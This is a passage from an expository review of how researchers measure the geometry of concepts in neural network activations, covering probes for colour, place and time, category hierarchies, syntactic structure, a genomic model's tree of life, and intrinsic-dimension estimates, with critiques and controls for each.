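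Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task passes the test in every network that solves the task, under fairly mild assumptions. Passing the test without a restriction on the map is therefore no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The two main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer and that, for each possible output, every layer has some activation that leads to it. An unrestricted map can then recover the exact input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce an activation that leads to this answer.

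Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They used sentences such as one where Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". When the map was a neural network, a simple algorithm for this task matched language models with random weights 100% of the time, even though such models can't do the task at all. When the map was linear, the match was nearly perfect only for a fully trained model, and it improved roughly as the model's performance did.

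The flexible maps worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that the training sentences did not. Testing a map on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is a reason to expect a linear code. Otherwise, they recommend some compromise between a map's accuracy and its complexity, though they know of no principled rule for choosing it.

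This objection mostly does not apply to the belief-state results, because their maps were linear. The onion edit is also far more restricted than Sutter and colleagues' maps, with one vector for each token and scales that change smoothly with position. Csordás and colleagues got the idea for it by inspecting the gates after both linear searches had failed on the smallest networks. However, the edit also worked in networks that did not receive their own outputs and so could not have an onion code. It worked 41% of the time in 64-dimensional networks of this kind, compared with 87% in the onion networks. In the 1,024-dimensional ones it worked 98% of the time, so at that size its success is not evidence of an onion code.

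## Measured shapes of named concepts: colour, time and place

Many of the concepts that large language models represent have known values. Every city has a latitude and longitude, every film has a release date, and colour scientists have measured how different any two colours look. Researchers can therefore collect a model's activations for many values of a concept and check whether values that are close together have activations that are close together.

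### Comparing two tables of distances

A common way to do this is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience. The researcher makes one table of how similar each pair of items is in the model and another from the known values, then computes the correlation between the two. RSA doesn't fit a map from activations to the known values, so it avoids the overfitting that can make a probe misleading.

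For colour, the known values are usually coordinates in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space whose axes are lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow. Equal distances in this space correspond roughly to equal differences in how colours look. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) puts the smallest difference that people notice at about 2.3 units.

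RSA and plots can give different impressions of the same model. Modell and colleagues plotted the first three principal components of OpenAI's 3,072-dimensional text embeddings for colour names, leaving out dull and very bright colours. The names formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but later components often had clear structure too. The plot shows that the embeddings contain hue, but not that hue accounts for most of the distances between colours. A high RSA score can also mislead, because a few broad clusters may be enough to produce it.

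### Colour in models trained on text

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, tested three early transformers trained only on text. Their colour data came from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. For each of 18 common colour words, they averaged the CIELAB coordinates of the samples given that name. They also put each word into 366 simple sentences and averaged each model's activations across them.

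Kendall's τ measures how well the two tables match. For every two pairs of colours, it compares which pair is more similar in each table. τ is the share of comparisons where the tables agree minus the share where they disagree. In BERT, one of the three models, the best layer reached 0.24, which means about 62% agreement, where chance would give 50%. The match was also coarse, in that "violet" was close to "purple", "lavender" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "black", but the order within such groups didn't consistently match.

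A linear map from activations to CIELAB explained about three quarters of the variance, after subtracting what it explained when the colours were shuffled. This is weaker evidence than the RSA result, because even random vectors for the 18 words should do well on this test. Abdou and colleagues represented each colour sample by a weighted average of the vectors for the words people had used for it. If half the people called a sample "blue" and half called it "green", its vector was halfway between the vectors for those words. A linear map that sends each word to its average colour will then put the sample between blue and green, roughly where it belongs, wherever the model had placed the two words.

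Later studies asked models about colours instead of measuring activations. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave GPT-3 examples of colour names with their RGB codes, which list the amounts of red, green and blue light. The examples were mostly primary colours, secondary colours and shades of red. They then tested GPT-3 on colours from elsewhere in the space, such as navy blue, and it named 23% correctly. GPT-3 might have memorised a table of codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole colour space, which gave every name a new code but kept the relations between colours. Accuracy was 21% after the rotation, compared with 11% when they assigned names to codes at random.

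GPT-3 therefore made some use of the relations between colours. But *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) overstates the result when it takes GPT-3's performance to suggest a colour geometry nearly identical in structure to RGB space, especially since the scoring counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red".

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, sounds and tastes. The best model's correlation with human ratings was:

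| Pitch | Loudness | Colour | Consonants | Taste | Timbre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because the ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated at only 0.46. When Marjieh and colleagues arranged the tones so that similar ones were close together, they got a spiral with one turn per octave, which matches how Western listeners hear pitch.

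These results are about the models' answers, which may not reflect distances between activations. The prompts also identified colours by hexadecimal codes, a way of writing RGB values, so a model could have compared the numbers. Human similarity judgements may not behave like distances either. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cites the psychologist Amos Tversky's argument that they break the mathematical rules for distances, such as the rule that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A.

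Loyola and colleagues again examined activations, this time in six newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which also compares two tables of similarities and gives 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated tables. In samples of 122 English colour descriptions, the five text-only models' scores peaked at 0.20 to 0.26 and fell to 0.08 to 0.17 by the last layer.

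A linear probe on Mistral 7B could distinguish warm from cool colours with 96.7% accuracy. Hue can be easy to read from a model's colour representations even if it has little influence on the overall distances between them. Loyola and colleagues argue that better geometry predicts better probe accuracy, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they computed were statistically significant.

### Whether word statistics are enough

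A text-only model might have learned about colours through simple word statistics or through something more elaborate. The 2021 results favour word statistics. A table of which words occur within three words of each other reached a τ of 0.17. The word embedding fastText reached 0.23, almost the same as BERT's best layer and better than its average layer, at 0.19. RoBERTa, one of the other transformers, reached 0.33, but only in its best layer and for colour words without a sentence around them, a set-up in which scores varied widely between layers.

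The newer measurements fit this explanation. In three of the five text-only models, the match with CIELAB peaked at layer 0, before the model had processed any context. Loyola and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a description, so "dark green" and "light green" had similar vectors partly because they share a word. This may also be why descriptions with a basic colour word matched CIELAB about four times as well as descriptions without one, such as "dull teal".

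The language of the prompt matters too. Russian has separate basic words for dark and light blue, and when Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name colours in Russian, it also split the blues in two, though not at quite the same boundary as Russian speakers. GPT-4's training included images, but this does not seem to have helped it with colour in particular, since its advantage over earlier models was about as large for pitch and taste. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) reports a comparison of sixteen networks that process images directly, in which CLIP, which learns from pictures paired with text, matched human colour judgements most closely.

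### Place and time on a straight readout

Linear probes recover locations and dates well. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through the Llama 2 models and fitted linear probes for latitude and longitude. In the largest model, R² on held-out places was 0.91 for the world, 0.86 for the United States and 0.36 for New York City, where many of the places are obscure. R² was 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network never improved R² by more than 0.02.

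A probe could produce a map even if the model had none. Suppose the model only represents which country a place is in, with a separate direction for each country. The probe can then assign each direction the average latitude and longitude of its country, which puts every French town in the middle of France. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving out whole countries when they fitted the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. This error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when countries were left out, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

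Places in the missing countries usually appeared in the right direction relative to the rest of the map, but not in the right position. This counts against the simplest version of the objection, though the model might still represent regions that cross borders. Leaving out a whole century of historical figures made almost no difference.

A linear probe can recover places and dates even if the places don't lie on a flat map or the dates on a straight line. Suppose a model represents a date z, scaled to run from 0 to 1, by the point (z, √(1 − z²)). The dates then lie on a quarter of a circle, but a probe can read z perfectly from the first coordinate. A probe can also read latitude approximately from a point's position on a globe. On a globe with radius 1, the point's height above the plane of the equator is the sine of its latitude, which is 0.5 at 30 degrees and 0.87 at 60 degrees, and keeps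 rising up to the pole. Longitude is harder, because any weighted sum of the globe's three coordinates rises around half of the equator and falls around the other half. A model would need further dimensions to correct this.

### Learning what to probe for

An ordinary probe tests only the function the researcher chose, such as the year. Modell's method for recovering manifolds, the Manifold Probe, also learns the function. It starts with a flexible family of smooth curves and finds the function of the year that a linear readout predicts best, with a penalty for sharp bends. It then repeats the search for further functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

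Modell took his data from Gurnee and Tegmark. In Llama 2 7B, the best function for release dates was almost exactly the year. For 17,381 American places, the best function was easier to read than either latitude or longitude, so the model's coordinates seem to differ from those on our maps. Modell then combined the first 32 functions to make them easier to interpret, and many of the resulting functions were concentrated on individual states.

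This complicates the objection about countries. A linear readout can recover state membership from a map that bends through enough dimensions, and it can also recover a rough map from separate directions for the states. Linear readouts alone therefore can't establish whether the model has a map or separate directions.

Modell's steering experiment also shows that information can be readable at a layer without the model using it there. For 1,400 works, he added the curve's vector for a target year, multiplied by 100, to the activation at the last token of the title. This worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on when the work came out, and had no effect from layer 20 onwards. But the release date was about as readable in those later layers as in the middle ones. Presumably the model had already copied the information to later tokens. The method also needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands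 of examples for the largest models.

### Scoring rival shapes

*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) points out that steering along a fitted curve shows causal use without comparing named shapes. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, developed a method for making that comparison. The researcher first proposes a shape by writing down the distance that it implies between any two values. If y is the date, running from 0 on 1 January to 1 on 31 December, and δ is the difference between two dates, three of the options are:

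- line: δ
- circle: 2 sin(π × the smaller of δ and 1 − δ)
- clusters: 0 if the two labels are equal, and 1 otherwise.

New Year's Eve and New Year's Day are as far apart as possible on the line but at the same point on the circle. The method then finds the linear projection of the activations, usually to three dimensions, whose distances best match the proposed ones. The score is the "stress" on prompts that it did not use for fitting:

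S = Σ (projected distance − proposed distance)² / Σ (proposed distance)²,

where lower is better.

Tiblias and colleagues compared seven shapes in eight models. Each prompt described three people and ended with a question about time whose answer was one of their names. At the last token of the prompt, the best shapes were:

| Question | Best shape | Models out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it first, given calendar dates? | Circle | 7 |
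| Who was born in a given season? | Clusters | 8 |
| Whose workshop ends first, given its start and length? | Logarithmic line | 8 |
| Who does it more often? | Logarithmic line | 8 |
| Who is oldest, given events from 1900 to 2000? | Half circle | 6 |
| Who did it last, given clock times? | Circle | 7 |

On the logarithmic line, the steps from days to weeks, weeks to months and months to years are about equally long. Tiblias and colleagues caution that this result may come from their prompts, in which the time intervals had similar spacing. For cities, a sphere fitted better than a flat map, a cylinder or distances along the Earth's surface.

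The scores for different shapes were often close, and it took 500 rounds of resampling to clearly identify the best one. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that models may hold several valid shapes at once. A simpler explanation is that a linear projection from thousands of dimensions may be able to arrange twelve months in almost any shape, as it can with seven weekdays. The test prompts are a weak check on this because they contain the same months as the fitting prompts. Randomly shuffled labels gave much worse scores, so the method doesn't find shapes in everything. But it can only rank the shapes that someone proposes, and the top-scoring shape is the one that is easiest to project onto, which may not be the shape of the activations themselves.

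The circle for dates is also odd because it puts January next to December, and a model has to keep them far apart, as on a line, to decide who took a bus first in a year. The circle may simply be how models represent dates in general. A close fit to a circle also doesn't guarantee correct answers. The instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B had a better fit than the instruction-trained Llama 3.2 3B, but answered 38% of these questions correctly, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while Llama answered 81% correctly.

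To test whether Llama 3.2 3B uses the dimensions their method found, Tiblias and colleagues added noise to the model's first-layer activations. Noise in just two of those dimensions lowered accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the information in the two dimensions, but noise destroys a line as easily as a circle, so the experiment doesn't show that the shape matters.

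### How context moves a concept

In Llama 3.2 3B, the same birthdays formed a circle at the end of the prompt when the question was about who is oldest, and clusters when it was about who was born in summer. A measured shape may therefore depend on the sentence the researcher chose. The choice would matter little if a new context moved every concept by the same vector, because the distances between concepts would stay the same.

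Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, found that no single direction accounts for most of the variation in how prompts shift a model's representations of words. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and five others, which asked the model to think of, for example, a word's category or the feelings it evokes. For each word, they subtracted the activation under the neutral prompt from the activation under each of the other prompts to get a displacement. Across 23 models, the main direction of variation accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance in these displacements.

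Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. These relationships were weak, with correlations mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 in size, but they appeared in all four models that Hu and colleagues examined in detail.

Words that moved similarly in one model also tended to move similarly in another. Hu and colleagues predicted a word's displacement in one model by averaging the displacements of other words in that model, giving more weight to words that had moved similarly to it in a different model. These predictions were better than chance. They also report that the similarity between models' representations of the concepts themselves is not fully explained by co-occurrence statistics, and that it collapses if the context is scrambled.

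## Measured geometry of categories and hierarchies

A category such as "mammal" has members and a place in a hierarchy (every dog is a mammal, and every mammal is an animal), but no numerical value like a city's coordinates or a film's release date. WordNet, a database of English, records these hierarchical relations for thousands of words. In 2024 researchers used it to test whether language models represent categories as the corners of a simple shape, and whether the step from a category to one of its subcategories is at a right angle to the category's own vector. Critics soon showed that random words could produce similar pictures.

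### A vector for "animal"

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) studies the last step of a language model. Each token y in the vocabulary has a fixed unembedding vector γ(y). The model scores y as the next token by taking the dot product of γ(y) with the final activation, then turns the scores into probabilities.

Because only the dot products matter, the angles between unembedding vectors are partly arbitrary. We could stretch all of these vectors in one direction and shrink the activations to match, and no probability would change. Park and colleagues therefore measure angles with a causal inner product. Under it, two concepts are perpendicular if they can vary freely, like the language of a text and the sex of the person it describes. They estimate it by whitening, which subtracts the average unembedding vector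 and rescales the rest so that the vocabulary varies equally in every direction:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − average of γ).

Parallelogram analogies rely on contrasts such as man and woman, but "animal" has no natural opposite. Park and colleagues instead define its vector ℓ by its effect when added to an activation. It should make animal words more likely without making "dog" more likely relative to "robin". Adding ℓ changes the score of a word y by ℓ · g(y), so this dot product must be the same for every animal word. With a suitable origin, it is zero for all other words. Park and colleagues then set the length of ℓ so that the dot product for animal words equals the square of that length.

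An invented example with three coordinates meets all these conditions:

animal = (1, 0, 0), mammal = (1, 1, 0), bird = (1, 0, 1).

| Token | g(y) | Dot product with animal | With mammal | With bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| robin | (1, −1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| trout | (1, −1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| oak | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the animal vector raises the scores of dog, robin and trout equally, while adding the mammal vector raises only dog's. The step from animal to mammal is (0, 1, 0), which is perpendicular to the animal vector. Park and colleagues prove that the step is perpendicular whenever such vectors exist. If it had a component along the animal vector, making animals more likely would also favour mammals over other animals. The mammal and bird vectors both include the animal vector, so they are not perpendicular and have a cosine similarity of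 0.5.

Park and colleagues also prove that mutually exclusive categories form a simplex if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. The simplex is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. If mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, no step along it could make fish more likely without also changing the balance between mammals and birds. The sides can differ in length, so the result shows only that k categories span k − 1 dimensions, as almost any k points in a high-dimensional space do.

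### 957 categories from WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048-dimensional representations, and repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3-8B with similar results. They used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they fitted a vector to 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%. The theory predicts a score of 1 for members and 0 for other words. In most categories, the held-out members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens, the average for held-out members also fell to about 0.

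Park and colleagues then added the difference between the animal and plant vectors to the final activation. On average, this multiplied the probability of an animal word relative to a plant word by about 170 and hardly changed the probability of a reptile word relative to a mammal word, though threefold changes in either direction were common for individual reptile-mammal pairs. This test adds little to the measurements of geometry, because no layers follow the final activation. For any text, the change in the log of the probability ratio is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. They had also fitted the vectors to the same words they used in the test.

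The main prediction was that the vector from parent to child is perpendicular to the parent's vector. The cosine similarity between the two was close to 0 across the hierarchy.

### Why nonsense categories pass

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that the right angles and simplices are trivial in a space with so many dimensions. They ran Park and colleagues' code on five categories of roughly 100 unrelated things each, and on randomly generated unembedding vectors instead of a trained model's. Both tests produced plots similar to the originals. Joy and sadness also looked perpendicular, although one might expect them to point in opposite directions.

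Random vectors in high dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is a sum of many small positive and negative terms, which mostly cancel. Its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1/√n in n dimensions. For Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.022, so the angle is typically within about 1.3 degrees of a right angle. Whitening strengthens this effect. In a model with no more tokens than dimensions, it could make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, ignoring the subtraction of the average.

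However, this doesn't fully explain the result for parents and children. If the two vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the difference between them (child minus parent) would make an angle of 135 degrees with the parent (a cosine of −0.71). To get a right angle, the child's vector has to be the parent's vector plus a component perpendicular to it.

Made-up categories can meet this condition too, as an example from Golechha and colleagues shows with a small correction. Suppose six tokens, a to f, have perpendicular vectors of length 1. We declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and that a is also a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its tokens, then

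blegg = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0) and lant = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0).

The step from the parent category, blegg, to its child, lant, is (2/3, −1/3, −1/3, 0, 0, 0). Its dot product with blegg is 2/9 − 1/9 − 1/9 = 0, so the two vectors are at right angles. This fails when Golechha and colleagues add the token vectors instead of averaging them, but averages have the length that Park and colleagues' definition requires. The right angle appears only because the child's words are also among the parent's words.

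### What survives better controls

The first version of the paper by Park and colleagues had no shuffled or random-parent controls. A co-author of the paper replied to the critics in the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier post with some of the same experiments, and pointed out that the plot of joy and sadness did not use a vector for joy. With both vectors, the cosine between sadness and joy was 0.22. The cosine between sadness and the difference of the two was 0.68, far from the right angle (a cosine of 0) that the theory predicts for a parent and child.

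The revised paper has better controls. When Park and colleagues replaced each parent with a random category, the cosines moved far from 0, so the right angles aren't just a property of high-dimensional spaces. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors, the right angles remained, as expected from the example of the bleggs. They then separately chose 70% of each category's words, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. The cosines stayed near 0 for the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

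Together with the results on held-out words, this is good evidence that the members of a real category share a component that random words lack. The nonsense plots looked convincing because, in 2,048 dimensions, there is almost always a vector that has the same dot product with any 100 given words. In their animal plots, Park and colleagues had shown the same words they used for fitting, and the critics reused their code.

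The simplices are weaker evidence because random categories also form them. A reader of the earlier post repeated the test with tokens drawn at random from Gemma's vocabulary and again got simplices, though smaller ones than for animals. Finding a simplex is therefore not informative by itself, though its size may be.

The right angles also depend on whitening. When Park and colleagues subtracted the average vector without whitening, the cosines were no longer close to 0. Their method covers only the unembedding layer and concepts that a single token can express. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) uses linear maps to study intermediate layers and names longer than one token, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category of baseball players.

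### Trees from word counts

A model could have these right angles without any special mechanism for hierarchies. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, extend the theory that Karkada and colleagues applied to months. Words that are closer in WordNet occur together more often. If d is the number of steps between two words in the hierarchy, their entry in the co-occurrence table is on average about

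1.967 e^(−1.235d).

In one example, a tree has "organism" at the top, "animal" and "plant" below it, and "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree" at the bottom. A list with 1 for bird, −1 for fish and 0 for the other words is an eigenvector of the table, because every other word is equally far from bird and fish, so the 1 and −1 cancel in its row. The eigenvalue is the formula's value at distance 0 minus its value at distance 2, or 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80. The eigenvector that separates animals from plants involves all six words below "organism" and has a larger eigenvalue, about 2.71, so PCA finds the broad division before the finer ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for any binary tree in which the table's entries are positive and fall with distance.

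They tested the prediction on 15-word trees from WordNet, with up to 5,000 trees for each top word. The main components of both word embeddings and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors matched the theory much better than they did after shuffling. Vectors built from the formula alone also reproduced Park and colleagues' result, with angles close to but not exactly 90 degrees. The theory is the best explanation so far for the right angles that remain after the controls, so those angles, like the circle of months, are weak evidence of a special mechanism.

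Park and colleagues report that they found no connection to hyperbolic geometry in the language models they studied, although it once seemed more natural than flat geometry for representing hierarchies. The number of branches in a tree can double at every level, while the circumference of a circle in a flat plane grows only in proportion to its radius. In hyperbolic space, circumference grows exponentially, so even two dimensions have room for a large tree. Nickel and Kiela used this property in 2017 to design embeddings for hierarchies, and *The Geometry of Meaning* (2025) proposes representing hierarchies in spacetime instead. Such designed embeddings show that a tree fits into a space, but not that language models use that space.

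### Directions for grammatical relations

The grammar of a sentence also forms a tree. In "The cat chases the mouse", links connect "chases" to its subject, "cat", and its object, "mouse". In 2019 John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found a linear projection of a model's activations in which the squared distance between two words approximates the number of links between them. Squared distances suit trees because, if each link is a step of length 1 in its own perpendicular direction, Pythagoras' theorem makes the squared distance equal to the number of links. But distance alone can't distinguish "The cat chases the mouse" from "The mouse chases the cat".

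Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024), in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, added direction to this code. For each pair of linked words, they subtracted one word's activation from the other's, and trained a "polar probe" to make these differences parallel for links of the same type and perpendicular for links of different types. The distance between two words then shows whether they are linked, and the direction shows the type of link.

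The polar probe was trained on 11,827 annotated English sentences. On new sentences, two links of the same type were better aligned than two of different types 95% of the time, compared with 74% for Hewitt and Manning's probe and 80% for the raw activations. A polar probe trained on a model with random weights scored 50%, the level of chance, so the probe can't create the pattern by itself. At layer 16 of Llama 2 7B, the polar probe recovered 63% of links with the correct words, type and direction. It worked best with 128 dimensions, far fewer than the model has.

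The random model is a strong control, but the right angles between link types are weaker evidence than they seem, because Diego-Simón and colleagues trained the probe to produce them. They suggest that the raw activations score well because word classes, such as nouns and verbs, form clusters. The direction from a word in one cluster to a word in another is roughly the same for any pair of words, so part of the polar code may reflect word class.

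The two parts of the code also conflict in some sentences. In "the old red car", both adjectives have the same type of link to "car". If the steps from "car" to each adjective were identical, "old" and "red" would be at the same point, although they are two links apart. The probe can therefore only approximate both parts at once.

### The tree of life in a genomic model

Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes a DNA language model trained on genomes from all domains of life. In 2025, Michael Pearce and colleagues at Goodfire, which helped develop the model, reported that its activations reflect how closely species are related. They averaged activations over stretches of DNA from each of more than 2,400 bacterial species and compared distances between the averages with distances on the evolutionary tree. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) lists this finding and the ring of weekdays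 as examples of geometry that mirrors the world.

The bacteria seemed to lie on a curved surface, so Pearce and colleagues linked each species to its nearest neighbours and measured the shortest paths through these links. They also trained a linear projection to a flat space in which angles match evolutionary distances. *(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) repeated the analysis with 2,458 species and got much lower correlations with evolutionary distance:

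| Distance in the model | Goodfire | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Shortest path through neighbours | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| Angle in the fitted flat space | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The gap in the last row is larger than it looks, because Goodfire tested its projection on whole branches of the tree that it had left out of the fitting, whereas the replication tested its projection on the same species it had used for fitting. The replication took its species from three chunks of Evo 2's training data and may have covered the tree unevenly. Goodfire had not said which species it used and had not fully specified its training settings.

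Both analyses found some relation to evolution, but its strength is uncertain. Related bacteria have similar preferences among codons, the three-letter units that specify amino acids, so a model that tracked only these preferences would place many related species close together. Computing the same correlations from codon counts would show how much of the result codon preferences explain.

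## Statistics of all activations together: dimension, anisotropy and extreme values

Researchers can also measure all of a layer's activations on ordinary inputs, without choosing a concept such as colour or a category such as "mammal". They ask how many dimensions the activations occupy, how evenly their directions are spread, and whether a few entries are much larger than the rest. The answers affect how far we can trust the plots and similarity scores that researchers use to find rings, such as a ring of weekdays. These measurements can't reveal such a ring themselves, because it is a tiny part of what a layer represents.

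### Estimating dimension from two neighbours

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe them without losing much information. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because one angle locates each point on it. PCA instead counts the dimensions of the flat space that contains the points, which is 2 for a circle. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the representations of character counts form a curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but PCA needed six components to describe them.

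TwoNN estimates intrinsic dimension using only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) derives the estimator from the fact that the volume within a distance r of a point grows as r^d in d dimensions. If the points are spread evenly on this small scale, the ratio of the second distance to the first exceeds m with probability m^(−d). The median ratio is therefore 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a surface and 1.07 in ten dimensions.

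For N points, the logarithm of the probability of the observed ratios is

N log d − (d + 1)(log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N),

which is highest when

d = N / (log μ₁ + log μ₂ + … + log μ_N).

Suppose five points lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 4, 6 and 7:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second nearest | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Ratio μ | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
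| log μ | 1.386 | 1.099 | 0.405 | 0.693 | 1.099 |

The logs add up to 4.682, so the estimate is 5/4.682, or about 1.07. This is close to 1 partly by luck, because there are so few points.

The method needs irregularly spaced points. If the seven weekdays were at the corners of a perfect heptagon, each day's two nearest neighbours would be equally far away. Every ratio would be 1 and its log 0, so the formula would divide by zero.

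TwoNN works well on curved data when the sample is larger. Facco and colleagues got an estimate of 2.01 for 2,500 points on a rolled-up sheet. They also tried a flat sheet with slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate was 2 with about 1,000 points, but it rose as they added more, because neighbours were then close enough together for the noise to matter. An estimate therefore always depends on scale. They regard this as useful, since in practice we want to count the directions in which the data vary appreciably.

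### A peak in the early layers

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to 14 networks that classify photographs. The estimated dimension typically rose in the early layers and then fell, a profile they call a hunchback. In two of the three families of networks, it peaked at 100 to 120. In the last hidden layer, which had 512 to 4,096 units depending on the network, it was between 12 and 25. Networks with a lower dimension in this layer made fewer mistakes on new images, with a correlation of 0.94 between dimension and error.

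In the last hidden layer of one network, PCA needed about 200 components to capture 90% of the variance, while TwoNN gave an intrinsic dimension of about 18. Ansuini and colleagues took this gap as a sign that the activations lie on a strongly curved manifold. They also generated random data with the same variances and correlations but no curvature, and for these data TwoNN gave a dimension about 100 times higher.

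*Prune and distill* (2022) found the same rise and fall across four areas of the rat's visual cortex. It cites a conjecture that the rise comes from discarding information about brightness and contrast. If those two properties account for most of the differences between images, removing them lets many weaker differences show.

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, studied transformers trained on proteins and images. In the protein models, the dimension peaked at 20 to 32, fell to between 5 and 7 for most of the remaining layers, and rose again at the end. They measured how meaningful each layer's representations were by the share of a protein's ten nearest neighbours, excluding close relatives, that were distant evolutionary relatives. This share was highest in the low-dimensional layers, at about 80%, and fell to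 40% in the last layer.

In language models, meaning seems to appear at the peak itself. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) ran 20-token passages through five open models and recorded the activation at the last token. Using a relative of TwoNN that compares more distant neighbours, they found a clear peak in all five models. The estimated dimensions were in the tens, far below the 4,096 entries of each activation. Shuffling the tokens flattened the peak. In the layers at the peak, probes for grammar and plausibility reached roughly their best accuracy, while probes for sentence length got worse. Cheng and colleagues conclude that this is where a model first completes an abstract analysis of the text.

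They also found that models with an earlier peak predicted text better (a correlation of 0.65). But the 15 data points come from only five models, each tested on three collections of text, so this is weak evidence.

The two groups disagree about whether meaning is clearest during the peak or after it. Cheng and colleagues attribute this partly to method, because Valeriani and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a sequence and judged meaning by nearest neighbours. Both groups could be right about what they measured, because a trained probe can read a property that has little influence on which activations are close together, as with hue in the colour studies.

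### Why the true dimension can't rise

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that these peaks can't be peaks in the true dimension. Almost all the parts of a network are Lipschitz maps, meaning the distance between two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the inputs. Such a map can't raise dimension. It can stretch a curve or shrink it to a point, for example, but can't turn it into a surface. In language models, the true dimension is 0 in every layer, because a finite vocabulary allows only finitely many texts of a given length, and a finite set of points has dimension 0.

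Schulte and Rügamer measured the distances between activations in three language models. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. For example, if the distances to a point's two nearest neighbours grow from 1 and 2 to 11 and 12, their ratio falls from 2 to 1.09, and the estimated dimension goes up. The estimates also rose and fell with an entropy measure of how evenly the variance is spread over the principal components.

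This rules out the literal interpretation of the peak, but not the practical one Facco and colleagues intended. A layer can amplify directions in which the activations previously varied too little to matter, which increases the number of directions with appreciable variance even though the true dimension doesn't increase. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) describes the opposite case, in which multiplying one coordinate by a large factor makes the measured dimension fall to 1. So the peak is good evidence that early layers spread variance over more directions, and that in language models this depends on coherent text. The peak doesn't give the number of features, and its height is uncertain because estimates above about 20 tend to be too low.

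### A test of the manifold hypothesis

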